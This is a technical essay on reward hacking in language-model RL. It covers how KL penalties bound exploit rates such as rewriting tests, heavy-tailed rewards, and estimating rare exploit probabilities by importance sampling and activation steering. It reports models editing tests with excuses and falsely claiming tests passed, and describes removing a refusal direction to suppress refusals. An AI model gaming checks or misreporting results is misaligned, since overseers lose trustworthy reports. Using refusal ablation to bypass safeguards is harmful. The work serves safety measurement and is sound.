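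Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the KL penalty does work. They used a search algorithm to find a string of tokens that a reward model scored highly, and its probability under Llama 2-chat was about e^-1340. Producing that string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and increase the expected reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, the model in the running example could rewrite the tests in about 97% of its answers. It could do so because there are a huge number of ordinary ways to rewrite a test file, and their probabilities add up, whereas the search found a single, extremely improbable string.

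The D in these formulas is the divergence of the whole output. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why a per-token average can mislead. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a 256-token conversation. The base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's lines, and a sentiment classifier scored the student's lines to produce the reward. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a cap of 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

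In both cases the agent used much of its KL budget on the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silent turns, the base model tended to continue the pattern, so further silence added almost no KL divergence. The researchers then lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, which lowered the budget per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20 nats.

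Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a teacher. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model trained to predict people must give some probability to simple behaviour it has never seen, because its data cannot rule that behaviour out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that behaviour, so a small divergence from the base model doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the people it imitates. Estimating p avoids part of this problem because it measures what the base model would do, without assuming anything about its training data.

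The limit applies to how often a model produces exploits, not to how much reward each exploit brings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a KL limit can fail to control the total reward when extreme rewards are common enough.

### Comparison with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. The model's weights stay the same, but the returned answers follow a new distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of this distribution from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers give this upper bound as the exact value.

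For n = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats. If exploits outscore everything else, best-of-n returns one whenever the batch contains one, so its exploit rate is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx np = 0.1\%$$

for p = 10^-6. Yet the data-processing limit for 5.9 nats is 48%, and some policy with that divergence does exploit in 48% of its outputs.

The gap arises because most of best-of-n's divergence comes from selecting among ordinary answers. If the reward model gives every answer a different score, the best of 1,000 usually comes from the top fraction of a percent of ordinary answers. This selection moves the distribution far from the base model's but adds few exploits. When scores are all different and answers are long, the figure of 5.9 nats is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single output. If that output is 300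 tokens long and each token has probability 0.9, δ is about 2 × 10^-14 and the error is below 10^-7 nats.

With a pass-or-fail grader, the divergence is much smaller. Suppose again that the base model never solves the problem honestly. In 99.9% of batches, every answer then earns zero, and picking one at random reproduces the base model's ordinary answers. The exploit rate is still 0.1%, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, a thousandth of what the formula gives. Exploit rates can differ greatly at the same divergence, and the reverse is also true, so D sets an upper limit on the exploit rate but doesn't predict it.

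Best-of-n also depends only on the ranking of the scores. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the top-scoring output is almost worthless and has a base probability of 0.5%. It scores 1.00, and the runner-up scores 0.92. At β = 0.05, the top-scoring output makes up only a third of the reward-tilted distribution, because its lead of 0.08 is small relative to the penalty. With 4,096 draws, best-of-n returns it almost every time. Once np is well above 1, even a tiny score advantage is enough for best-of-n to select the exploit. To reach a 50% exploit rate at p = 10^-6, it would need about 693,000 draws per prompt.

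### How accurate an estimate of p needs to be

An estimate of p that has the right order of magnitude is good enough for calculating the limit, because the limit depends on ln(1/p), and a tenfold error in p changes ln(1/p) by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If p is really 10^-6, an estimate of 10^-7 puts the KL divergence needed to always exploit at 16.1 nats instead of 13.8. For a KL budget of 5 nats, the limit on the exploit rate is 49% at p = 10^-5, 41% at 10^-6 and 35% at 10^-7.

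The exploit rate at the optimum is more sensitive to errors in p near the threshold, because a tenfold error in p changes the odds of an exploit tenfold. If β is set so that exploits make up half of the optimal policy's outputs when p = 10^-6, they would make up 9% when p = 10^-7 and 91% when p = 10^-5.

Overestimating p only makes the limit stricter than necessary, but underestimating it makes a dangerous setting look safe. Suppose that EleutherAI's mismatched figures, an estimate of 3.0 × 10^-9 and a counted rate of 2.9 × 10^-4, were two values of p for a single prompt, with Δ = 1 and β = 0.08. The optimal policy would exploit in 0.08% of its outputs under the first value and in 98.7% under the second.

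A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore use an upper confidence limit on p, the probability of all exploits together. Plain sampling can provide such a limit for known exploits. After 10,000 outputs without an exploit, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is 3 × 10^-4, so a model within 5 nats of the base model could exploit at most about 70% of the time. Sampling 300 times as many outputs, three million, without finding an exploit would lower that maximum only to 41%.

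For a budget of 5 nats to guarantee that exploits stay below 1%, p would have to be around 10^-220, and no feasible amount of sampling could confirm that. A single fixed string can be that improbable, as was the one Kwa and colleagues found, but a strategy that a model can carry out in many wordings is unlikely to be.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a version of the short formula for averages, so the same limit applies to the mean exploit rate across prompts when D and p are also means. The rate on an individual prompt can exceed that limit. A mean divergence of 0.1 nats over 1,000 prompts totals 100 nats. If p is 10^-6 on each prompt, that is enough for the trained model to exploit every time on seven prompts and remain unchanged on the other 993.

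This takes even less KL divergence when p varies across prompts. If the same mean comes from a single prompt with p = 10^-3, exploiting every time on that prompt requires 6.9 nats there, which adds less than 0.007 to the mean divergence. A developer who monitors only the mean could easily miss it.

### What a finite training run finds

Training would reach the optimum if it could compare all possible outputs, but a real run learns only from the answers it samples. Wahi makes this distinction between what a class of policies allows and what an optimizer finds within it. The difference can be large for rare exploits. With p = 10^-9 and β = 0.04, exploits make up 98.6% of the optimum's outputs, but a run that samples ten million answers at the base rate has about a 1% chance of encountering one.

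If a run produces exploits at the base rate p, their expected number is p times the number of sampled answers. A tenfold drop in p cuts that number tenfold but raises ln(1/p) by only about 2.3. An estimate of p that is good enough for the KL limit may therefore be too rough to predict whether a run will discover the exploit.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) measured how often a model finds an exploit as it samples more answers. It replaced 20% of the correct answers in a mathematics training set with "0" and trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own highest-scoring solutions. With two sampled solutions per problem, at least one matched a corrupted label in 4.3% of cases. With 16, at least one did in 28.1%. If each solution independently had a 2.2% chance of matching, the rates would be 4.3% and about 30%, which is close to the measured results. But the behaviour was thousands of times more common than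 the exploit in the running example, and training had already begun to change the model.

The KL penalty does little to prevent the first discovery of an exploit. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the objective as an ordinary reward minus β ln(π/π₀) for each output. When an exploit first appears, its probability is still close to the base model's, so the penalty is almost zero and nearly the full reward remains. At β = 0.05, a thousandfold increase in the exploit's probability subtracts only 0.35 from a reward of 1, leaving 0.65. The penalty starts to offset the reward only after the exploit has become much more common.

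*SAGE* (2026) argues that training with a KL penalty concentrates on outputs the base model already favours and systematically neglects rare ones, even when they earn a reward. The paper focuses on unusual but valid reasoning, which such training fails to develop. The same tendency would keep many rare exploits from spreading, so the exploit rate after a finite run can remain far below the rate at the optimum.

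However, once a run has found an exploit, it may overshoot. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty discourages a model from producing outputs that are unlikely under the base model, but not from dropping outputs that the base model would produce. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the base model already gives them some probability. If it always uses one of ten equally likely forms of an exploit, its KL divergence from the base model is only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, higher than if it exploited in every output but used all ten forms equally often.

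Dymetman expects such a collapse when the trained network cannot represent π\* exactly, as is usually the case. With a small β, the available policy that succeeds most often then scores highest on the objective, even if it is far from π\*. In a toy example with five outputs, one policy succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Another succeeds 93% of the time and stays close to the base model's mix of successful outputs. When β is small enough, the first policy scores higher. On a problem with both honest solutions and exploits, the final exploit rate could therefore depend mostly on which kind the run happened to reinforce first.

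Some recent training methods drop the KL penalty. All policies that always earn the full reward are then equally optimal, however far they are from the base model. The exploit's probability under the base model, p, therefore no longer determines how common the exploit is at the optimum, though it still affects how soon a run is likely to encounter it.

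## When a rare exploit carries very large reward

The reward a model gains from exploits is the exploit rate times the reward per exploit, so limiting the rate alone does not limit the gain. With p = 10^-9 and a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the exploit rate can reach about 0.7%. If the exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0, mean reward rises by at most 0.007. If a faulty reward model scores the exploit at 1,000, the same rate adds almost 7.

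Such scores are possible because most reward models end in a layer whose output has no upper limit, as Mroueh and Nitsure note in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The usual training data doesn't set the scale of the scores either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that reward models learn which of two answers people prefer but not by how much, so their errors can grow without bound even if training fits the preferences perfectly.

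### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a reward distribution describes how quickly the probability of a score above t falls as t rises, when the base model writes the outputs. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition of a heavy tail:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at} \Pr(r > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A power law such as t^-3 is one example. In a light tail, such as that of the normal distribution, this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential.

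To add 10 to the mean reward using only outputs that score t, a model must produce them at a rate of 10/t. The required rate falls as t rises, but the base model also produces such outputs less often. The table compares the KL divergence needed to reach the required rate for two tails of the base model's reward distribution that agree at t = 100.

| Score t | Rate needed | Nats, power-law tail t^-3 | Nats, exponential tail 10^(-0.06t) |
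|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 1.38 |

Under the power law, the model can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by exploiting less often but for higher scores, whereas under the exponential tail, the divergence it needs levels off at 1.38 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved the general version in 2024. If the base model's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within the limit. The proof for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but not that the reward model's errors are independent of the outputs' true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence must have nearly the same average quality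 as the base model, so its high reward reflects almost no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow large during training. Raising β doesn't restore a well-behaved optimum. With a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the reward-tilted distribution is infinite for every β, so that distribution doesn't exist. Real models' outputs have limited length, so the highest score and Z are finite, but a few extreme outputs can still account for most of Z.

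### What light tails guarantee

For light-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues show that a bounded KL divergence means a bounded gain, which shrinks to zero with the divergence. Mroueh and Nitsure give a formula for *sub-Gaussian* rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The precise condition, for a reward with mean μ under the base model, is that ln E[exp(λ(r − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Every policy within D nats then satisfies

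$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}.$$

With σ = 1, the gain is at most 0.45 at a divergence of 0.1 nats and 3.2 at 5 nats. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence, whatever the algorithm. For somewhat heavier tails, close to exponential, Mroueh and Nitsure add a term proportional to D to the bound.

The ordinary standard deviation can be much too small to use as σ in this bound. If the exploit scores 1,000 and has probability 10^-9, and all other outputs score 0, the standard deviation is only about 0.03. Using it would limit the gain to 0.014 at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, but the true maximum is almost 7. The smallest σ that meets the condition is about 155, which gives a valid but loose limit of 69. Nobody could estimate that σ from a sample that doesn't contain the exploit.

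Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the inequality with an equality for the optimal policy, whose gain is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They also express the gain as the covariance, under the base model, between the reward and exp(r/β)/Z, so a developer can estimate it before training. In their tests on summarization and safety, the estimate usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, but it settled more slowly when β was small.

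When an exploit is rare, the estimated gain can look stable and still be wrong. In the running example with β = 0.05, the optimal policy gains 0.998 on a problem the base model never solves honestly. A sample of 10,000 answers would almost always contain no exploit. The estimated gain would then be exactly zero, and a confidence interval computed by resampling those answers would have zero width.

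A bound on the reward also does not establish whether the outputs improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that they do under strong assumptions: the reward is true quality plus an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Mean quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The doubtful assumption is that error is independent of quality. Without it, the result can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from large errors on outputs of middling quality, so selecting for higher scores never raises mean quality much above 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why earlier experiments saw quality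 fall under optimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

### Measured tails of reward models

Their evidence for light tails came from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had written at temperature 1. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier. Their search for a high-scoring string also found nothing extreme enough to matter.

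A sample of 16,000 texts shows the tail only down to a probability of about 10^-4, so it would almost certainly miss an exploit with p = 10^-9. The search reached further into the tail but covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues warned that future reward models might have heavier tails.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues produced heavier tails by attacking a reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to maximize the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which received only the response's token IDs, not the prompt. Earlier work had shown that this kind of attack finds nonsensical token patterns with abnormally high scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier than a normal distribution's. The target model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The attack is artificial, but it shows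 that rewards can look light-tailed on ordinary text and become heavy-tailed once a policy searches for flaws.

### Penalties stricter than KL

Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀, it charges little for a huge ratio on a rare output. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, and the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 averages a power of it:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] - 1, \qquad D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

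As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). The policy that raises the exploit rate from p = 10^-9 to 0.7% is only 0.1 nats from the base model in KL, but its chi-squared divergence is about 46,000. A chi-squared budget of 0.1 would limit the exploit rate to 0.001%, so an exploit scored at 1,000 would add at most 0.01 to the expected reward.

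In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) combine a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, they prove that the optimal policy raises any output's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, those factors are 21 and about 5 × 10^8. In the running example, the exploit would make up about 0.002% of outputs instead of 99.8%. The cap also applies to correct solutions, so one with a base probability of 10^-3 could rise only to about 2%.

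Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, link the chi-squared divergence to true reward. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation ρ under the base model, then

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each σ is an ordinary standard deviation. Suppose the true reward has variance 1 and the proxy adds 1,000 to an unrelated exploit with p = 10^-9. The correlation is 0.9995, so the proxy looks almost perfect. For the policy that exploits in 0.7% of outputs, both terms in the brackets are about 6.8, and the guaranteed true gain is zero.

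In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. Using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used, and the KL runs varied by more than the 0.13 difference between these two scores.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers some heavy-tailed rewards. It requires a *sub-Weibull* tail, meaning that the probability of a score more than t from the mean is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K. Here θ = 2 corresponds to sub-Gaussian tails and θ < 1 allows heavy ones. For any policy, the gain is then at most

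$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\left[D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + c\right]^{1/\theta} + 2\right),$$

where C measures the spread of the reward and c depends on α and θ. A fixed Rényi budget therefore rules out unlimited reward. The bound is loose for small budgets, since it exceeds 2C even when the model hasn't changed. It also excludes power laws, whose tails are too heavy for any θ.

To test this, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because β was 1 throughout and a policy's Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than its KL divergence.

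### Pass-or-fail rewards

A grader that gives only 0 or 1 cannot cause catastrophic Goodhart, because mean reward can never rise by more than 1, but the exploit rate can still reach 100%. On a problem that the model never solves honestly, mean reward equals the exploit rate, so any limit on one also applies to the other.

Limiting the range of other rewards has the same effect, but it has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its developers clipped the reward. Because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the only successful answer in a group gets the same advantage whether it scores 1 or 1,000. This scaling evidently isn't enough by itself to prevent the collapse, since Zhang and colleagues saw it in GRPO runs.

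### Measuring KL divergence in actual training

A run without a KL penalty has no preset limit on D. A developer can measure D afterwards by sampling outputs from the trained model and averaging the log-ratio of their probabilities under the two models. A small sample may contain no exploits, which can make the estimate too low. If the trained model exploits in 0.7% of outputs, 100 outputs have about an even chance of containing none, and the measured divergence could then be slightly negative when the true value is 0.1 nats. By that stage the developer can also count the trained model's exploits directly, so a measured D is more useful for predicting a later run with similar settings.

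The limits use the divergence of whole outputs, whereas training software usually measures it per token. Even an average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 10,000 reasoning tokens. A divergence of 20.7 nats is enough for an exploit's probability to rise from 10^-9 in the base model to 100%.

Software often estimates the divergence at each token using only the token that was sampled. If s is that token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model, the common estimators are K1 = −ln s, K2 = (ln s)²/2 and K3 = s − 1 − ln s. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), K1 and K3 average to the true divergence, but K2 generally doesn't. Suppose a single token makes an answer an exploit, and training has raised that token's probability from 10^-6 to 50%. K1 and K3 then average 6.21 nats, while K2 averages 43.

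An accurate KL estimate can still produce the wrong penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared subtracting the estimate from the reward with adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. Of the four combinations of estimator (K1 or K3) and placement (reward or loss), only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it provides no systematic penalty at any β. In their runs on mathematics problems, K1 in the loss sometimes made training unstable, and K3 in the reward made training collapse.

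GRPO puts K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues found this stable, but their formula for the gradient implies a much weaker penalty on rare exploits. Averaged over the sampled token, K3's gradient is that of the KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, the reverse of the intended direction. When the exploit rate rises from p = 10^-6 to 50%, this divergence is 0.69 nats, compared with 6.21 in the intended direction. If one token decides between an exploit that earns 1 and an answer that earns 0, the best exploit rate under this penalty is about 1 − β, almost regardless of p. At β = 0.1 and the same p, that is 90%, compared with 2.2% under the intended penalty. The thresholds for β calculated from p therefore don't apply to these runs, but the limit based on a measured D still holds.

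*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt's own tokens, not to its answers. This kept exploit rates below 3% on three tasks, while standard training produced rates of up to 100%. Because the penalty doesn't measure how far the answers have moved, its value cannot serve as D, and the limits derived here cannot explain its success.

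## Importance sampling with a modified model

Estimating an exploit probability of 10^-6 to within 10% takes about 10^8 answers from the base model. If a researcher modifies the model so that half its answers are exploits, about 100 of its answers can be enough, provided it produces the different forms of the exploit in the same proportions as the base model. Importance sampling weights each answer from the modified model, called the *proposal*, to correct for the modification.

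### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let g be the proposal's distribution over outputs, with the prompt fixed and left out of the notation. Multiplying and dividing each term in the definition of p by g(y) gives

$$p = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\Phi(y) = \sum_y g(y)\,\frac{\pi_0(y)}{g(y)}\,\Phi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\left[w(y)\,\Phi(y)\right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{g(y)}.$$

The ratio w is the importance weight. To estimate p, draw N outputs from the proposal, add up the weights of the exploits and divide by N:

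$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i)$$

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p, for any proposal that gives positive probability to every exploit the base model can produce. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in this form. The proposal can give other outputs zero probability because they contribute zero to the sum.

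The weights take little compute. Sampling already produces the proposal's token probabilities for each answer, and one pass of the base model over the finished text gives the base model's. The weight is the product, over all tokens, of the base model's probability divided by the proposal's. The base model's probabilities must be computed at the temperature for which p is defined.

The ideal proposal is the base model conditioned on E, π₀(y)Φ(y)/p. All its outputs are exploits with weight p, so a single draw gives p exactly. But computing this proposal's probabilities requires knowing p, and sampling from it by discarding the base model's non-exploits takes an average of 1/p base-model outputs per exploit. A practical proposal can therefore only approximate it.

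A poor proposal can give a worse estimate than plain sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. A model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so the variance is finite if the proposal gives every exploit nonzero probability, but it can still be far larger than with plain sampling.

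### Two sources of variance

Yang and colleagues split the estimator's variance into two parts. Let g(E) be the proposal's exploit rate, and let π₀(·|E) and g(·|E) be the two models' distributions among exploits only. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-g(E)}{g(E)} + \frac{\chi^2\big(\pi_0(\cdot|E)\,\|\,g(\cdot|E)\big)}{g(E)}\right].$$

The first term is large when exploits are scarce under the proposal. The second is large when the exploits have unequal weights, which happens when the proposal makes some of them much more likely and others only slightly more likely. Some researchers also use the chi-squared divergence as a training penalty, but here it is computed only over exploits.

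For plain sampling, g(E) = p and the second term is zero, so the formula gives the usual relative error of 1/√(Np). If a proposal produces an exploit half the time and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among exploits, the bracket equals 1 and 100 samples give a relative error of 10%, however small p is.

Suppose the model in the running example can rewrite the tests by two routes. It replaces the whole file (route A) with probability 9 × 10^-7 and edits single lines (route B) with probability 10^-7. A researcher builds a proposal that takes route A in 5% of answers and route B in 50%, and keeps the base model's relative probabilities of answers within each route. An exploit by route A then has a weight of 1.8 × 10^-5, and one by route B has a weight of 2 × 10^-7.

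Route A never appears in 36% of 20-sample runs (0.95^20), and the estimate is then about 10^-7, a tenth of the true value. Another 38% of runs contain route A once and give almost exactly 10^-6. The remaining 26% contain it at least twice and give 1.9 × 10^-6 or more. The estimator is unbiased because these errors cancel on average across runs, but that doesn't help someone who has only one run.

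The runs that miss route A also look reliable. They contain about ten exploits, all with the same weight, and the usual formula gives a relative error of about 21%. More samples help in this case, since only 0.6% of runs of 100 answers would miss route A. But if the proposal took route A in 0.05% of answers, 61% of runs of 1,000 answers would still miss it.

| Proposal | Scarcity term | Unequal-weight term | Samples for a 10% relative error |
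|---|---|---|---|
| Base model itself | 10^6 | 0 | 10^8 |
| A 5%, B 50% | 0.8 | 14.4 | 1,522 |
| A 5%, B 0.56% | 17 | 0 | 1,700 |
| A 49.5%, B 5.5% | 0.8 | 0 | 82 |

The second and third proposals need almost the same number of samples, even though one exploits ten times as often as the other. The extra exploits all come from route B, which accounts for only a tenth of p. A high exploit rate under the proposal is therefore weak evidence of a good estimate.

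### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposals with activation steering. Each token has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer of the language model adds to. Steering shifts this vector in a chosen direction while the model runs, without changing the weights.

For harmful requests, the direction is associated with refusing. The researchers took the difference between each model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They repeated this at different layers and token positions, then used separate instructions to choose the direction whose removal best stopped refusals without disturbing ordinary answers. The proposal model removes a fraction λ of each activation's component along that direction. It is the same as the base model at λ = 0 and refuses less often as λ rises.

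For sycophancy and hallucination, the model answered questions under two kinds of system prompt, one encouraging the trait and one asking for helpful answers. A judge sorted the answers by whether they showed the trait. The difference between the two groups' average activations is a vector, and the proposal is to add it to the residual stream.

Stronger steering produces more of the target behaviour but also makes the weights more unequal. Angell and colleagues therefore also keep the proposal close to the base model by mixing the steered model's next-token probabilities with the base model's, and by switching back to the base model after a set number of tokens. After the switch, the two distributions are identical, so later tokens leave the weight unchanged. They tune the steering strength, mixing share and switching point with the cross-entropy method on 10% of the requests, then use the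 same settings for all of them.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that including the original distribution in the mixture limits the weights. If a tenth of all outputs come from the base model, no weight can exceed 10. That limit helps little when p is tiny. In the two-route example, if the steered part never took route A, only the outputs drawn from the base model could include it, and a 10% relative error would take about 9 × 10^8 samples, nine times as many as plain sampling. Mixing at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives an even weaker guarantee, because it limits the ratio to 10 for each token and therefore to 10^300 for a 300-token answer.

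Switching back early works well for harmful requests, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses. It may work less well for reward exploits, because a model could write 200 tokens of legitimate code before it edits the tests, and the steering would have to last until then.

Angell and colleagues report that their importance sampling estimates match those from brute-force counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They drew 1,000 samples per harmful request from the proposal and compared the results with counts from 10,000 base-model answers. They say 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4. For sycophancy and hallucination, they tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 questions per trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

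These comparisons don't extend to very rare outputs. The researchers excluded requests with a count of zero, which were more than 80% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. For a count of one, the 95% interval runs from about 3 × 10^-6 to 6 × 10^-4. One estimate, for Phi-4, is 5.0 × 10^-12. It could be right, but the estimate would usually also be very small if the proposal rarely sampled the main way the base model reaches a harmful answer.

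Liu and colleagues got much worse results when they used this method as a baseline for their own. They tested it on three categories of harmful request with Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run and averaging five runs:

| Category | Rate from counting | Steering estimate | Harmful share of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.3% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.9% |
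| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.4% |

The last column shows that steering barely raised the rate of harmful answers, and the rate fell in two categories. For disinformation, a single run of plain sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of about 19%, while the average of the five steered runs was off by 31%. The problem may be how Liu and colleagues tuned the proposal, since Angell and colleagues got large gains with the same model and benchmark.

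In another test, the proposal did amplify the event, but the estimates were still poor. The event was a small model writing a toxic story, which had a probability of 1.24 × 10^-5. Under the proposal, 45% of the sampled stories were toxic. Across runs of 14,336 samples, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5, compared with an expected value of about 2.9 × 10^-5 for plain sampling. Toxic samples were common enough that a shortage of them adds almost nothing to the variance. The spread must come from unequal weights and from runs in which the proposal failed completely, since about 11% of runs returned an estimate of zero.

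### Steering towards reward exploits

Steering can also make a model exploit its reward more often. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found a direction in the activations that tracks how badly a task is going. On a task where the model cheated in 41% of runs, adding this direction raised the rate to 75%, and doubling the steering strength raised it to 87%. The model kept cheating in the same way, by editing the test and giving an excuse such as a typo. This is encouraging for importance sampling, because a proposal should make the base model's existing ways of cheating more frequent.

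However, going from 41% to 87% multiplies the odds of an exploit by only about ten. If steering had the same effect on an exploit with p = 10^-6, the rate would rise to 10^-5, and a run of 1,000 samples would still usually contain none. Larger doses impaired the model. In 13 of 20 episodes, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after tool output showed that the test had failed.

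Other methods for finding reward-hacking directions differ in the examples they require. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) freezes the model's weights and trains a steering vector by gradient descent to make labelled passages of reward-hacking reasoning more likely, so it needs existing examples of the behaviour. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses no coding examples and derives a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of everyday sentences that differ only in whether someone takes an easy but illegitimate solution. A general direction of this kind might work for an exploit nobody has yet observed. Both papers aim to understand or reduce reward hacking, so their vectors still need to be tested for use in proposals.

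### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, turns the base model into a proposal distribution by training it without any examples of the event. For an event with probability 10^-9, collecting one example by plain sampling would take about a billion outputs.

In place of examples it uses a *surrogate*, a differentiable score S that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. The yes-or-no test Φ still defines the event, and the surrogate only guides training. When the event is the appearance of a particular token v, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the proposal gives to v at each of the n steps:

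$$S(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln g(v \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This gives a useful training signal even when v never appears, because the model assigns it some probability at every step.

Yang and colleagues argue that a surrogate must score every important form of the event highly but may also score other outputs highly. These false positives waste samples, since Φ later sets their contribution to zero. If the surrogate misses a form of the event, that form may almost never be sampled and may have a huge weight when it is. A necessary condition for the event can therefore be a good surrogate. For the event that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest scoring the delete command, which also occurs in failed attempts.

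Training maximizes the surrogate minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$S(y) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(g(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

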